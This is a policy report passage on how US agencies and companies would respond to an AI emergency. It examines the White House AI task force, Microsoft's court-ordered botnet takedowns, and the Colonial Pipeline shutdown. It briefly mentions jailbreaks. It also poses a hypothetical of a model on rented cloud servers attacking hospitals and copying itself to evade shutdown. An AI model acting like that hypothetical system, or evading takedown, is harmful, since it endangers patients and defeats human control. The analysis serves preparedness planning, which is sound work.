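In spring 2026, officials began to worry about AI models that could find flaws in other companies' software, especially Anthropic's Mythos. Axios reported that CISA did not receive access to Mythos when some other agencies did. CISA also had not replaced its chief AI officer, who left in 2025. Andersen joined early White House calls with technology companies about the models, but one source told Axios that he had little influence. In June, officials were still discussing whether to let CISA use Mythos to search federal networks for weaknesses (Kelley, 2026, *White House discussions are weighing giving CISA Mythos access*).

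Trump signed an executive order on AI and cybersecurity in early June. It assigned the Treasury a clearinghouse that would coordinate finding and fixing software flaws. An earlier draft had the White House, the NSA and CISA helping the Treasury set it up. House Homeland Security Committee Democrats (2026) objected that the job belonged to CISA and that the Treasury lacked the expertise. The Treasury has long experience with banks, which are among the most active participants in information sharing, but it has much less to do with water utilities or hospitals.

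The order did make CISA jointly responsible, with the Treasury and the NSA, for setting up a classified process for testing AI models, according to the Brennan Center, a law and policy institute. The center also described CISA as "in tatters" after nearly all its senior career officials left.

In July the White House announced a coordination group that links leading AI developers with companies that provide essential services. Claims Journal's *US Launching AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026) reported that Trump's order had assigned the task to the Treasury, the national cyber director's office, the Defense Department and the NSA. The group includes developers of open-source models, which anyone can download and run, but Sean Cairncross, then the national cyber director, did not name the companies.

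Like the JCDC, the group brings competitors together to share findings and avoid duplicating work. For example, if a developer's model finds a flaw in software that runs electrical substations, the developer can tell the utilities before criminals find it. The group's announced purpose is too narrow for an AI emergency. Members share flaws that AI has found in ordinary software, but the announcement doesn't cover a model that is itself causing harm.

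### The White House task force

The administration chose cooperation again in September. *White House unveils ‘super intelligence’ executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that on September 29 the White House issued another executive order and announced an accord with AI companies, and that the vice president praised the administration's preference for working with the companies instead of regulating them. Trump has called the accord "morally binding", which implies that a company could break it without breaking the law. Two days later, Cairncross warned against overregulation and called for closer collaboration with industry, according to *National cyber director* (Starks, 2026).

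On October 4 Trump announced the Super Intelligence Force, a task force to coordinate the government's work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it, and its other leaders are Andrew Ferguson, Scott Kupor and Emil Michael. It will consult infrastructure operators, AI companies, consumers, public interest groups and religious organizations, according to Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026). The News International's *Trump's Super Intelligence Force* (2026) noted that Trump had not said what powers it would have.

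The task force adopted its charter at its first official meeting on October 15. That began a 120-day period, ending in mid-February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle AI. *White House’s AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) reports that the members agreed to commission a report from the president's science advisers. It would cover AI's risks to infrastructure and computer security, its biological and dual-use (both civilian and military) risks, and "model control and accountability". That last topic could include what to do when a developer loses control of a model. Clayton said the meeting also set up protocols and committees, according to *US’s AI task force sets path for study and reviews* (Reuters, 2026).

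Michael, an undersecretary of defense, is responsible for building a system for AI companies to warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks that get a model to ignore its safeguards). *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) also describes a working group on the September accord, under Clayton and Cairncross. The task force's leaders told AI companies that they would not tolerate late notification or inadequate corrective action. The White House's account of the meeting did not mention any discussion of new laws or rules, so it is unclear what would happen to a company that reported late.

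That warning falls between a plain request and one backed by a threat of regulation. A developer may comply because it wants government contracts or fears a later law. But a company deciding whether to report an embarrassing failure immediately would have to guess the penalty for waiting.

The White House is also taking closer control of the experts it would need in an emergency. PBS News' *AP sources* (2026) reported in November that officials had asked staff at the Commerce Department's AI testing center to report informally to a White House office, which raised concerns about the center's independence. Later that month, Clayton was set to take over the White House cyber office temporarily while the Senate considered Kirsten Davies as national cyber director (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Intelligence chief Jay Clayton to lead White House cyber office*). He would then lead the intelligence agencies,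 the AI task force and the cyber office. This could speed up decisions in a crisis, but he would have to divide his attention among all three jobs.

### Why CISA is missing

CISA has had no visible part in the task force. *White House AI task force faces expertise, partnership challenges* (Geller, 2026) reported that the agency was "nowhere to be seen" when Trump announced the group. A month later, *As the White House touts its AI task force* (Geller, 2026) reported that public discussions of the task force still left CISA out. Experts told Geller that without the agency, the group could stumble in its work with infrastructure operators. CISA may be contributing privately, but an operator looking for a contact would have no way of knowing that.

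The administration does not appear to have given a public reason. A person familiar with Trump's thinking told Axios that Trump associates CISA with its former director Chris Krebs, who called the 2020 election the most secure ever held. Axios published this single anonymous account months before the task force existed, so it concerns the agency in general. CISA's staff shortage is a simpler explanation, although the administration's own cuts caused much of it.

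Vinh Nguyen, a former chief AI officer of the NSA, wrote in the Council on Foreign Relations' *Five Ways to Make the New AI Task Force a Success* that industry self-regulation can be effective, but that safety and public trust also require companies to work with the government and others with a stake in AI. The JCDC spent four years building that kind of collaboration for cybersecurity. A new body can invite the same companies, but it cannot quickly replace the working relationships between their engineers and CISA's staff.

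### What these groups can ask for

Some infrastructure companies have started to plan without waiting for the government. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure, a coalition that includes JPMorgan Chase and AT&T, launched in February 2026. Its main goal is to change how the country prepares for a major cyber crisis, Geller reported. Its members own systems that would need protection in an AI emergency, and they can agree in advance which systems each would disconnect. But they have no more authority over an AI developer than any other customer.

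None of the groups has announced a power to compel a company to act:

| Group | What it can ask companies to do | What it cannot require |
|---|---|---|
| JCDC | Share findings, help write plans, act against an attacker on their own networks | Membership, a report or any action |
| July coordination group | Tell affected companies about software flaws and coordinate repairs | That a developer reveal a flaw or an operator fix it |
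| White House task force | Report incidents early, correct them and keep to the September accord | Under its announced powers, a report or the withdrawal of a model |
| Alliance for Critical Infrastructure | Plan for a crisis and share resources | Action by any company outside the alliance |

An executive order alone does not change this, because it can direct federal agencies but cannot give them new powers over companies. The task force could ask an agency that already has such a power to use it, and that threat may make the task force's requests more persuasive.

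Suppose a developer discovers that one of its models is running on servers rented from three cloud companies and is attacking hospitals. The JCDC has worked with the largest cloud companies since 2021, but under its AI playbook, danger to patients is handled through other procedures. The task force wants to receive the developer's report, but it has not said publicly who would then call the cloud companies or what those companies should do. The developer could call them itself, but each company would then have to decide whether to cut off a paying customer, perhaps on a competitor's word.

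## How do Microsoft and the government take down a botnet?

A cloud company may hesitate to cut off a paying customer at a competitor's request, but it has little choice once a judge orders it to. Microsoft has obtained such orders since 2010 to break up botnets, which are networks of infected computers that criminals control. Its Digital Crimes Unit, a team of investigators and lawyers, has filed around 40 cases against criminals and state-backed hackers since 2008, according to Microsoft's *Scaling cybercrime disruption through innovation and AI* (2026).

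### From mapping the servers to cleaning the computers

An infected computer does little harm until it reaches a command server, which sends it instructions. Some malicious programs contain the server's numerical internet address, while others contain a domain name, such as a .com address, which the criminals can point to a new server if they lose the old one. The companies that can break the connection include registries, which keep the master list of names for an ending such as .com, registrars, which sell those names to the public, and hosting companies, which rent out the servers.

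Investigators begin by finding the servers that control the botnet. For TrickBot, a botnet that spread ransomware, they analyzed about 61,000 samples of the malicious program. Microsoft's *New action to combat ransomware ahead of U.S. elections* (2020) describes how they then watched infected computers receive instructions and recorded the addresses the instructions came from. Some malicious programs make the servers harder to find by using a formula to generate new domain names. When Microsoft acted against the Necurs botnet in 2020, its engineers worked out the formula and blocked more than six million names that the criminals could have used later.

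The lawsuit comes next, and a judge can act on it quickly, as in a recent case over Amadey and StealC. Amadey is a program that helps attackers get into computers, and StealC steals passwords from them. Microsoft's *Amadey-StealC* (2026), the web page where the company posts the court papers, lists a complaint dated June 10, 2026, in the federal court in Miami. Microsoft sued five unknown people, listed as "John Does 1-5", and asked the judge to keep the whole case secret temporarily. The next day the judge sealed the case and issued an ex parte temporary restraining order, a short-term court order granted after hearing only one side, before the other side is told.

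Secrecy matters because criminals who heard about the suit could move to new servers before anyone blocked the old ones. Federal court rules allow an order without notice only if the plaintiff shows that it would suffer immediate and irreparable harm before the other side could be heard. The order expires within 14 days unless the judge extends it or the defendants agree to a longer period. Microsoft needs a preliminary injunction to keep the servers offline for the rest of the lawsuit. The defendants can object before the judge grants one, but they rarely do. Agence France-Presse's *Microsoft uses law to cripple hacker spam network* (2010) noted that botnet operators were unlikely to come to court to argue for the right to reconnect with their machines.

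Microsoft then delivers the order to the companies that have to carry it out. In the Miami case, Microsoft wanted registries and registrars to transfer the domains to it or disable them, prevent anyone from changing them without a court order, and preserve their contents as evidence. The case became public on June 24, and the judge issued a preliminary injunction on July 7, less than four weeks after the complaint. Microsoft notified the defendants electronically, partly through the same web page, and gave them 21 days to answer or risk losing by default.

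Transferring a domain to Microsoft makes infected computers contact Microsoft instead of the criminals. Suppose a malicious program on a dentist's computer contacts a .com domain every ten minutes for instructions. Before the takedown, the registry's records direct those requests to the criminals. Once the registry changes the records, the requests reach a Microsoft server, called a sinkhole, which sends no instructions and logs the computer's internet address. Microsoft can pass the address to the dentist's internet provider, which can identify the customer who was using it and send a warning.

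The malicious program is still on the dentist's computer, and someone has to remove it. Microsoft offers free removal tools, and internet providers and national computer emergency teams help reach the owners of infected computers, but many owners never act. Three days into Microsoft's first takedown, Cranton (2010), then a senior Microsoft lawyer, acknowledged in *Cracking Down on Botnets* that the computers were still infected, although the criminals had lost control of most of them.

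### Why a court accepts harm to Microsoft

To sue in an American civil court, a company has to show that it has been injured itself, not just that criminals are hurting the public. Microsoft's lawyers have therefore assembled several legal claims under which a botnet injures Microsoft as well as the people whose computers it infects.

The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act is mainly a criminal law, but it also allows a victim of unauthorized access to sue, typically after losing at least $5,000. The cost of investigating an attack and protecting its systems can easily put Microsoft above that amount. Trespass to chattels is a much older claim, for interfering with someone else's movable property. Microsoft used it in 2010 against the operators of Waledac, a botnet that sent junk email. In 18 days of December 2009, Waledac's computers had sent about 651 million messages to Microsoft's Hotmail service,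 using server capacity that Microsoft paid for.

Microsoft could make a trademark claim because TrickBot altered Windows on the computers it infected but left the Windows name on it. In the complaint, quoted in Security Boulevard (2020), Microsoft argued that users would wrongly blame the company for their computer problems and think less of its brands. A judge can accept that argument without deciding how much money each infected customer lost.

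Microsoft has added legal claims over time. In the TrickBot case it sued for copyright infringement for the first time, because the criminals had used its software code. More countries have copyright laws than computer crime laws, so the company hoped to reuse the claim abroad. In the 2026 Miami case it used the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act, a law aimed at organized crime, in a new way. Different criminals had developed Amadey and StealC, but both tools relied on the same servers, so Microsoft's lawyers could treat everyone involved as part of one conspiracy and pursue both tools in a single suit.

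Before granting an emergency order, a judge also considers whether the plaintiff will probably win, whether money could compensate for the harm later, which side would suffer more from a wrong decision, and what the public interest requires. A botnet case is strong on all four. Nobody can collect damages from an unknown person who may be in another country, and criminals have no right to keep using other people's computers.

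The registries and hosting companies have done nothing wrong, so the judge needs another legal basis for ordering them to help. Microsoft has relied on the All Writs Act, a 1789 law that lets federal courts issue the orders they need to make their decisions effective. In 1977 the Supreme Court held that a judge could use it to make a telephone company help the FBI record the numbers a suspect dialed, partly because the burden on the company was small. Switching off a few servers is a similarly small burden. But a US judge generally cannot compel a hosting company that operates only in another country, so Microsoft needs the company to help voluntarily or foreign police to step in.

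### Four takedowns and how long they lasted

Microsoft has used much the same method since its first case, while the police have taken a growing part.

| Case | Federal court | What Microsoft cut off | Time to effect | Government's part | Criminals' return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Waledac, February 2010 | Eastern Virginia | 277 domains | Most infected computers lost contact within 3 days of the order | None announced | Suspected successor by September 2011 |
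| TrickBot, October 2020 | Eastern Virginia | 120 of 128 known servers | 12 days from filing | US Cyber Command acted separately | New servers within days, attacks through 2021 |
| Lumma, May 2025 | Northern Georgia | About 2,300 domains | 8 days from filing to announcement | Justice Department, Europol and Japan joined in | New domains within a day, near its old level in about 2 months |
| Amadey and StealC, June 2026 | Southern Florida | More than 200 servers | 14 days from filing to announcement | Europol coordinated police action | StealC rebuilt, second takedown in November |

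Waledac was the easiest to disrupt because it relied so heavily on .com names. Martin (2010), in *Microsoft tackles Waledac*, reported that the order forced VeriSign, which runs the .com registry, to cut off all 277 domains. Infected computers could also pass instructions directly to each other, so Microsoft used technical countermeasures against those links. Waledac never recovered. In September 2011 Microsoft acted against Kelihos, another spam botnet, which Microsoft's investigators suspected was a new version of Waledac.

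TrickBot's operators resisted harder. Microsoft obtained its order on October 6 and announced the operation on October 12 (Bajak, 2020, *Microsoft tries to take down a global criminal botnet*). The judge told nine data centers and service providers to block the botnet's traffic and disable its servers (Washington Examiner, *Microsoft and partners shut down major botnet*). At first the operators seemed largely unaffected and started adding replacement servers. SecurityWeek reported that by October 18, Microsoft and its partners had disabled 62 of the original 69 servers and 58 of 59 new ones. The hosting companies had to keep acting as new servers appeared, so a single round of disconnections would have achieved much less.

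US Cyber Command had also attacked TrickBot, tampering with files on the botnet's servers in September, according to IBM's *Trickbot rising*. IBM's researchers concluded the following year that the gang had recovered from both operations. The gang's TrickBot campaigns continued off and on through 2021 and faded only in the last months of that year, when the criminals moved to newer tools, according to Dark Reading's *Trickbot Comes Up With a New Set of Tricks*. But Microsoft had timed its action to protect the US election on November 3, 2020, and a few weeks of disruption may have been enough for that.

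Lumma was a password-stealing program that its developers rented to other criminals. It infected more than 394,000 Windows computers over about two months in the spring of 2025. Microsoft sued on May 13, eight days before the public announcement, according to its *Disrupting Lumma Stealer*. Microsoft sent more than 1,300 of the captured domains to its sinkholes, while the Justice Department took over Lumma's control panel, and Europol and Japan's cybercrime center targeted servers in Europe and Asia, SecurityWeek reported. The Justice Department called Microsoft's suit an "independent civil action", so the two efforts ran in parallel under separate court orders.

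After the department seized two Lumma domains, the operators told their customers about three new ones, which the department seized the next day. The operators kept rebuilding, and by July 2025 the security company Trend Micro was seeing Lumma attacks at close to their old level. Microsoft has since added Lumma to a program that speeds up the removal of new malicious domains.

In the 2026 case, Microsoft had been tracking Amadey while Europol and several national police forces investigated StealC. They found the shared servers when they combined their information. When the operation was announced, Microsoft said it had cut off criminals' control of more than 18,000 computers. It had linked the two tools to over 140,000 infected computers in the first two weeks of May, so this early count probably covered only part of the problem. The wider police operation, which also targeted a program called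 SocGholish, dealt with 326 servers and 142 domains over two weeks, according to a Europol announcement carried in *Global Cyber Strike Disrupts SocGholish, Amadey, and StealC Malware Networks* (Albanian Daily News, 2026).

StealC was back within five months. Police dismantled more than 100 servers in the rebuilt network that November, Martin (2026) reported in *European authorities take down SteaIC malware servers for second time this year*. Investigators had traced the network to a "bulletproof" hosting company, one that ignores complaints about its customers. The FBI had seized the company in October. Police made no arrests in November, so the people who rebuilt StealC may be free to do it again.

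Some judges have appointed a monitor to oversee a Microsoft case for years, which lets the company seize new domains without starting a new case. One case against Russian state hackers began in 2016 and had a monitor until March 2025. Microsoft and a partner also seized 66 domains used by another Russian group, Star Blizzard, and then took 75 more through a supplemental filing, according to the law firm Crowell & Moring.

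Microsoft's *Disrupting cyberthreats since 2008*, the company's list of its own cases, says sustained pressure persuaded the criminals behind the ZeroAccess botnet to abandon it. Arrests can also follow. In February 2026, an Egyptian court imprisoned members of a group that sold phishing kits, 15 months after Microsoft seized 240 of the group's domains.

These results are hard to judge because Microsoft mostly counts servers and domains, which criminals can replace. Few published figures show how many thefts or ransomware attacks a takedown prevented. The four cases suggest that a court order can disrupt a network within days, but the effect often lasts only months if the operators remain free. Responders to an AI system that could copy itself to new machines would also need to keep finding and disconnecting servers.

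### The No-IP outage of 2014

Microsoft's most damaging mistake involved a legitimate Nevada company, Vitalwerks, whose No-IP service gives a permanent name to a home or office computer whose internet address keeps changing. Customers use the name to reach things like security cameras and small business servers from elsewhere. Criminals also used the service, and Microsoft traced two widespread families of malicious software, Bladabindi and Jenxcus, to names that No-IP had given out.

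In June 2014, Microsoft sued two men whom it accused of creating and spreading the software. It also sued Vitalwerks under seal. The judge let Microsoft take control of 23 No-IP domains without hearing from Vitalwerks. Microsoft planned to receive all the traffic for those domains, block requests for the malicious names and pass everything else on to No-IP.

The plan failed when Microsoft carried it out on June 30. Requests for innocent names also went unanswered, and No-IP estimated that 1.8 million customers lost service. *Microsoft Seized No-IP Domains, Millions dynamic DNS users affected* (Paganini, 2014) likewise put the number of people affected in the millions.

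Microsoft replied that a technical error had temporarily cut off some customers whose devices were not infected. It said it had restored all service by the next morning and regretted the inconvenience. No-IP disputed that service was back to normal. Microsoft had also argued that No-IP did too little to keep criminals off its service. No-IP said it had a long record of dealing with abuse reports and that Microsoft had never contacted it before going to court.

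Microsoft returned the domains within days, and the companies settled on July 9. Microsoft accepted that Vitalwerks had not knowingly taken part in the crimes. According to their joint statement, Vitalwerks took corrective action as soon as it saw the evidence, and the companies agreed to disable the malicious names permanently. This suggests that contacting Vitalwerks first might have achieved the same result without the outage. In its list of cases, Microsoft describes the operation as a success and doesn't mention the customers who lost service.

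The same technique worked in 2012, when Microsoft took control of 3322.org, a Chinese service that hosted more than 70,000 malicious domain names. Microsoft blocked over 609 million connections in 16 days and then settled with the operator, who agreed to work with China's computer emergency team to block the malicious names. The technical difficulty is separating harmful traffic from legitimate traffic at full scale, and a judge who hears only from the plaintiff has little chance to find out whether the plaintiff's servers can do this.

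### When the government leads

The Justice Department can also take down a botnet itself, and its powers go further than Microsoft's. In April 2011 it acted against Coreflood, a botnet that had infected about two million computers and stolen banking passwords. The department sued 13 unknown defendants in federal court in Connecticut under laws that let the government seek injunctions against fraud and illegal interception, so it did not have to show harm to any company's brand or servers. Federal agents used warrants to seize five command servers and 29 domains.

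The judge then allowed the authorities to have a substitute server command the malicious program to stop running, which American authorities had not done before. A nonprofit called the Internet Systems Consortium operated the server, and infected computers reached it when they contacted the old domains. The program started again whenever the owner restarted the computer, so the server had to keep repeating the command. Within about ten days, the number of requests from infected computers in the United States fell by roughly 90 percent. The FBI later removed the program from about 19,000 computers with the owners' written consent.

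Sending commands to victims' computers is risky. A command could crash a hospital's machine, for example, and the hospital might never know who sent it. A sinkhole that only receives requests is safer, but it leaves the malware running.

The government now removes malicious software more directly. On November 12, 2026, the US Department of Justice announced in *Gootloader Malware Disrupted in International Cyber Operation* (2026) that it and the FBI had removed a program called Gootloader from more than 100 servers, with a court's authorization. Criminals had used Gootloader in ransomware attacks on at least 44 American victims, who lost about $28.8 million.

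Private groups still helped. The Shadowserver Foundation, a nonprofit that tracks malicious networks, worked with internet providers to identify infected computers and notify their owners. The same international operation also targeted StealC and a third program, and police from nine countries seized 235 servers and 257 domains in all, according to *International operation dismantles malware networks, exposes 6.4 million stolen credentials* (Otto, 2026).

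So the two methods overlap, even though the government leads one and Microsoft leads the other. The government relies on private experts to find victims, and Microsoft sometimes relies on government force. In 2011, for example, US Marshals helped Microsoft seize the Rustock spam botnet's servers at several hosting facilities under a civil court order.

### Who volunteers and who has to obey

Microsoft's part is voluntary, because no law requires it to bring these cases. It pays for the investigators and lawyers, but it benefits because many victims are its customers and the criminals often use its products to reach them. Banks have a similar reason to join. Their information-sharing center joined Microsoft as a co-plaintiff against TrickBot, which stole from customers' bank accounts. The health sector's center has joined several other cases.

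The registries and hosting companies have different incentives. A criminal who rents a server may be a paying customer, so the hosting company gains little by closing the account. Once the court order arrives, a US company has to comply. The order also protects a company that would have helped anyway, because a customer who loses service will find it hard to sue over something a judge required.

The model therefore relies on a company volunteering to bring a case and a court compelling third parties to act. It works well when someone has enough money, expertise and self-interest to sue, and when the companies under order lose little by obeying. It also leaves gaps, because Microsoft chooses its cases and has brought about two a year (40 in 18 years). Criminals who harm people without harming a company like Microsoft may never face such a suit unless the government brings one.

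Police forces have been working more closely with companies. In a March 2026 case against Tycoon 2FA, a service for stealing login details, Microsoft seized 330 domains under an order from a federal court in New York (Microsoft, 2026). It was the first time the company had worked through a Europol program for joint action by public and private partners.

Microsoft's most recent announced case, in October 2026, followed a tip from Japanese police about phishing, in which criminals send fake messages to steal passwords. Microsoft obtained a court order against three phishing platforms and disabled more than 20,000 connected accounts (Greig, 2026, *Microsoft takes down 3 major phishing platforms used by Chinese cybercriminals*). It was also removing criminal infrastructure from its own services, which a company can often do under its terms of use. It needs a court order when someone else controls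 the servers or domains.

### If the system belonged to a company with lawyers

The botnet method fits some AI emergencies well. In December 2024, Microsoft sued a group that had stolen customers' access keys to its Azure OpenAI service and sold the access to people who made sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft obtained a court order to seize the domains the group used, and the AI service kept running for everyone else. Similarly, if thieves copied a developer's model onto rented servers, the developer would probably have good legal claims and could ask a judge to order the hosting companies to switch those servers off.

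The situation is different if the dangerous system is the developer's own product, running on computers it controls or rents legally. If the developer is willing to stop it, nobody needs a lawsuit, and the developer can act faster than any court. A court matters when the developer refuses, delays, or offers only to close one customer's account when outsiders think it should withdraw the whole model. Such a case would lack several features that make botnet cases easy.

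The case for secrecy would be much weaker against a frontier AI developer. A judge can hear a botnet case without the defendants because a warning would help them escape. An AI developer has a known address and a legal department, and would be unlikely to disappear if a court called. A judge could hold a hearing by telephone the same day, so letting the developer respond might delay an order by only hours. But a developer with good lawyers could dispute whether its model had caused the harm, ask for time to bring in experts, and appeal, whereas usually nobody contests Microsoft's evidence in botnet cases.

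The legal claims would also fit poorly. The Computer Fraud and Abuse Act does not allow private suits over the negligent design of software, so a hospital could not use it just because a developer had built an unsafe model. Trespass to chattels generally requires an intentional act, and a developer whose model broke into a hospital's network by itself would deny intending the break-in. A trademark claim would make sense only if the model misused somebody's brand. The hospital might have a negligence claim, but courts have little experience stopping an AI service on that basis.

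A plaintiff that wants an emergency order normally has to provide security, which compensates the other side if the order turns out to be unjustified. For a botnet the amount can be small, because criminals have no lawful business to lose. If an AI model earned its developer $20 million a day, a 14-day shutdown would cost the developer $280 million in sales, and businesses that depend on the model would lose money too. Few hospitals could put up that much as plaintiffs. The federal government does not have to provide security, but it would still need a law that allowed it to sue.

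A judge would probably look for a narrower order, such as blocking the model's access to the internet while leaving other uses available. Such an order could still harm others. In the No-IP case, Microsoft's filter was supposed to affect only the criminals, but it failed and cut off many other people. The developer would understand its own system better than the plaintiff or the judge, so hearing from the developer before ruling might help the judge avoid a similar mistake.

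Evidence would also be harder to obtain. Microsoft can study a botnet from outside by examining malicious programs and watching infected computers, but the records that show what an AI model did, and whether it is still doing it, may exist only on the developer's systems. An outsider might see strange traffic without knowing which model was responsible or whether a person was directing the model.

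A judge could also order the cloud provider to disconnect the developer, just as judges order hosting companies to disconnect criminals. However, the Supreme Court's 1977 decision allows such orders only if they do not unreasonably burden the third party. Switching off a few rented servers easily meets that test, but cutting off one of a provider's largest customers might not, and both companies would argue this in court. Proposals for court-approved AI shutdowns would have to include clearer legal authority for such an order and a procedure fast enough to be useful.

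## Why did Colonial Pipeline shut itself down?

On May 7, 2021, Colonial Pipeline stopped the largest fuel pipeline in the United States without a court order or a request from any official. Criminals had locked some of its office computers with ransomware, and a supervisor halted the pipeline before the company knew how far the intruders had gotten. The pipeline carries gasoline, diesel and jet fuel from Gulf Coast refineries as far as New York Harbor and supplies about 45 percent of the fuel used on the East Coast.

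### The morning of May 7

The intruders had entered on April 29 through an old remote-access account that Colonial no longer meant to use. The account required only a password, with no second check such as a code from a phone. Idaho National Laboratory's *DarkSide Ransomware Attack on Colonial Pipeline* (2022) links the account to a collection of leaked passwords on the dark web. The intruders copied about 100 gigabytes of data before they encrypted Colonial's files. Their ransomware came from DarkSide, a group that supplied it to other criminals for a share of the profits.

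An employee found the ransom note just before 5:00 a.m. Eastern time and told the operations supervisor at the control center, who ordered the shutdown. Joseph Blount, Colonial's chief executive, told a House committee that staff began the shutdown at about 5:55 and had confirmed by 6:10 that all 5,500 miles of pipeline had stopped (Blount, 2021, *Testimony of Joseph Blount*). The supervisor didn't need Blount's permission, because Colonial gives every employee "stop work authority" to halt operations if they see a threat to the safety of its systems.

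Colonial took only 15 minutes to close the pipeline, but about an hour had passed since the employee found the note. It had previously stopped parts of the system for hurricanes, but it had stopped all of it only once, for a couple of hours at the start of 2000, when people feared computers would mishandle the new date.

When Colonial shut down the pipeline, it did not know how the intruders had got in or whether they had reached the separate network that controls the pipeline. Blount later told senators that even a 1 percent chance that they had reached it would have justified the shutdown (Senate Committee on Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs, *Threats to Critical Infrastructure*, 2022). Colonial also could not rule out a physical attack, so employees drove more than 29,000 miles along the route looking for damage. They also kept the pipeline under pressure, reading the gauges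 by hand, so that it could restart sooner.

Investigators have not shown that the intruders reached the controls. Four days after the shutdown, CISA and the FBI had seen no sign of this, and Mandiant, a security firm hired by Colonial, had found no evidence of it by June. The supervisor could not have known this at 6 a.m., and waiting to find out would have meant running the pipeline for days with controls that might not be safe.

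### Was billing the real reason?

Another explanation appeared within days. Three people briefed on the matter told CNN that the attack had hit Colonial's billing system and that the company stopped because it might not be able to work out what customers owed, according to KEYT's *Colonial Pipeline not likely to pay millions in ransom demanded by hackers*. Mediaite's *Colonial Pipeline Shut Down Distribution Because It Couldn't Bill Customers* (2021) reports that the journalist Kim Zetter had published the same explanation four days earlier. When CNN asked about the billing explanation, a company spokesperson did not answer directly and said that Colonial had taken systems offline to contain the threat.

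The billing explanation is plausible because Colonial moves fuel that other companies own and has to track whose fuel is going where. The shutdown also affected the system that handles those companies' shipping requests, according to Argus Media's *Ransomware halts Colonial Pipeline operations*. E&E News' *Colonial touts cyber 'best practices.' It was still hacked* described a similar weakness in natural gas pipelines. An operator that lost its commercial systems might have to stop because it could not be sure where every delivery was going, and so might not get paid.

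But the timing favors the safety explanation. The supervisor gave the order within about an hour, when the company had barely begun to learn what the attackers had locked. The CNN report also said that Colonial had not paid the ransom, when it had paid days earlier, so at least some of CNN's sources did not know what the company's leaders were doing. And Colonial could run the pipeline without some of its finance systems. Blount told senators on June 8, almost four weeks after the restart, that the company was only then bringing back seven of them, though he did not say whether these included billing.

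Colonial probably shut the pipeline down because it feared for the controls, but damage to its office systems seems to have helped keep the pipeline closed. One of CNN's sources said that the restart took time partly because the billing system was central to running the pipeline normally. Blount said that his operations team had considered running the whole pipeline by hand, but concluded that repairing the critical office systems would be quicker.

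Blount had an obvious reason to emphasize safety in front of Congress, and the evidence that would show why Colonial shut down the pipeline is not public. As Idaho National Laboratory noted, nobody has released a technical report on the attack.

### Whom Colonial told

Colonial called the FBI's Atlanta office that morning. The FBI, which had a team in California that specialized in DarkSide, arranged a second call that included CISA for just after noon. At 12:37 p.m. Colonial told its shippers that it had "network issues". It publicly confirmed the ransomware attack the next afternoon.

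CISA learned of the attack when the FBI called it. Brandon Wales, then CISA's acting director, told senators he did not think Colonial would have contacted the agency itself. Blount disputed this, saying the company would have called CISA if the FBI had not offered to. Either way, CISA depended on someone choosing to tell it about the attack.

The White House put the Department of Energy in charge of the federal response. Blount briefed the department at least once a day, at 5 p.m., while the other agencies listened. This saved his managers from repeating themselves to each agency. He later urged Congress to name a single point of contact for future attacks.

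Members of both parties on the House Committee on Homeland Security objected that the job belonged to CISA and the Transportation Security Administration (TSA), which is responsible for pipeline security. The committee's chairman, Bennie Thompson, also complained that the government had not classed the attack as a "significant cyber incident" under its own policy, according to the committee's *Cyber Threats in the Pipeline* (2021).

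Colonial shared technical evidence of the attack with the FBI and CISA but did not want CISA's technical help, which Thompson said it had repeatedly turned down. It relied on Mandiant instead and told the firm to answer any questions from the two agencies. Colonial therefore chose who examined its network, and officials learned what they could from Colonial and Mandiant.

### What officials did during the shutdown

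With the pipeline closed, officials tried to move fuel by other means. The Stack reported that the federal agency for truck safety had declared a regional emergency to help move fuel by road. Drivers could work longer hours, and some trucks could carry more fuel. The Environmental Protection Agency relaxed gasoline standards in affected states, which let suppliers sell fuel normally barred there. The Department of Homeland Security gave individual companies waivers from the Jones Act, which reserves shipping between American ports for American vessels. These measures removed legal limits on firms that already wanted to deliver fuel, so officials did not have to compel anyone.

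CISA also used Colonial's evidence to warn others. It published advice with the FBI within four days and later added technical details that other companies could use to look for the same intruders. More than 8,000 people joined a CISA call about the attack.

Private companies also worked with federal agencies to cut off the attackers. The intruders had sent the stolen data to intermediary servers inside the United States. According to KEYT, the companies and agencies took a key server offline on Saturday, May 8, and Colonial recovered the most important data.

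### The ransom

The ransom note demanded $4.8 million, which would double if Colonial delayed. On the evening of Friday, May 7, Blount decided to negotiate through outside specialists, who paid 75 bitcoins, then worth about $4.4 million. Blount said they paid on Saturday, but *Colonial Pipeline paid hackers nearly $5 million ransom in cryptocurrency* (Turton, Riley and Jacobs, 2021) dated the payment to Friday.

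The FBI discourages ransom payments because they reward criminals and encourage more attacks, but the choice was legally Colonial's. In written answers published by the U.S. Congress, the company said it knew the FBI's position. It said it did not mention paying during the calls on May 7 because it had not yet decided whether to pay. The FBI said on one call that the attackers were not under US sanctions. Such sanctions could have made a payment illegal.

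Blount said he paid to have every possible tool for restarting the pipeline and that he put the country's interests first. It is unclear how much the payment helped. Turton and colleagues reported that the attackers' decryption tool was so slow that Colonial kept using its own backups. Blount told senators the tool worked but was "not perfect". Colonial described its backups as critical to a quick recovery.

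Colonial's cooperation with the FBI did help recover part of the ransom. The company gave the FBI the address of the attackers' bitcoin wallet on Saturday afternoon, and on June 7 the Justice Department announced that it had recovered 63.7 of the 75 bitcoins. That was 85 percent of the coins but only about half of the ransom's original dollar value, because bitcoin's price had fallen. EBSCO (2024) values the recovered coins at about $2.3 million.

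### Five days without the pipeline

Colonial began restarting the pipeline on the evening of May 12, about five and a half days after stopping it. At its usual 100 million gallons a day, the pipeline would have carried roughly 550 million gallons in that time. Employees ran some small sections by hand, so the shortfall was somewhat smaller.

Senator Josh Hawley said at the hearing that nearly 16,000 gas stations had run out of fuel. Prices rose, and drivers made the shortage worse by buying more than they needed. Blount described people filling garbage bags with gasoline and fighting in line.

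The shortage continued after the pipeline restarted. Bussewitz and Tucker (2021) reported in *Ransom paid, fuel is flowing—but the Colonial Pipeline mess will linger* on May 14 that long lines remained across the Southeast, partly because of delays in getting fuel to stations. Colonial had warned that supplies would take several days to return to normal.

### Why it was fast, and who paid for it

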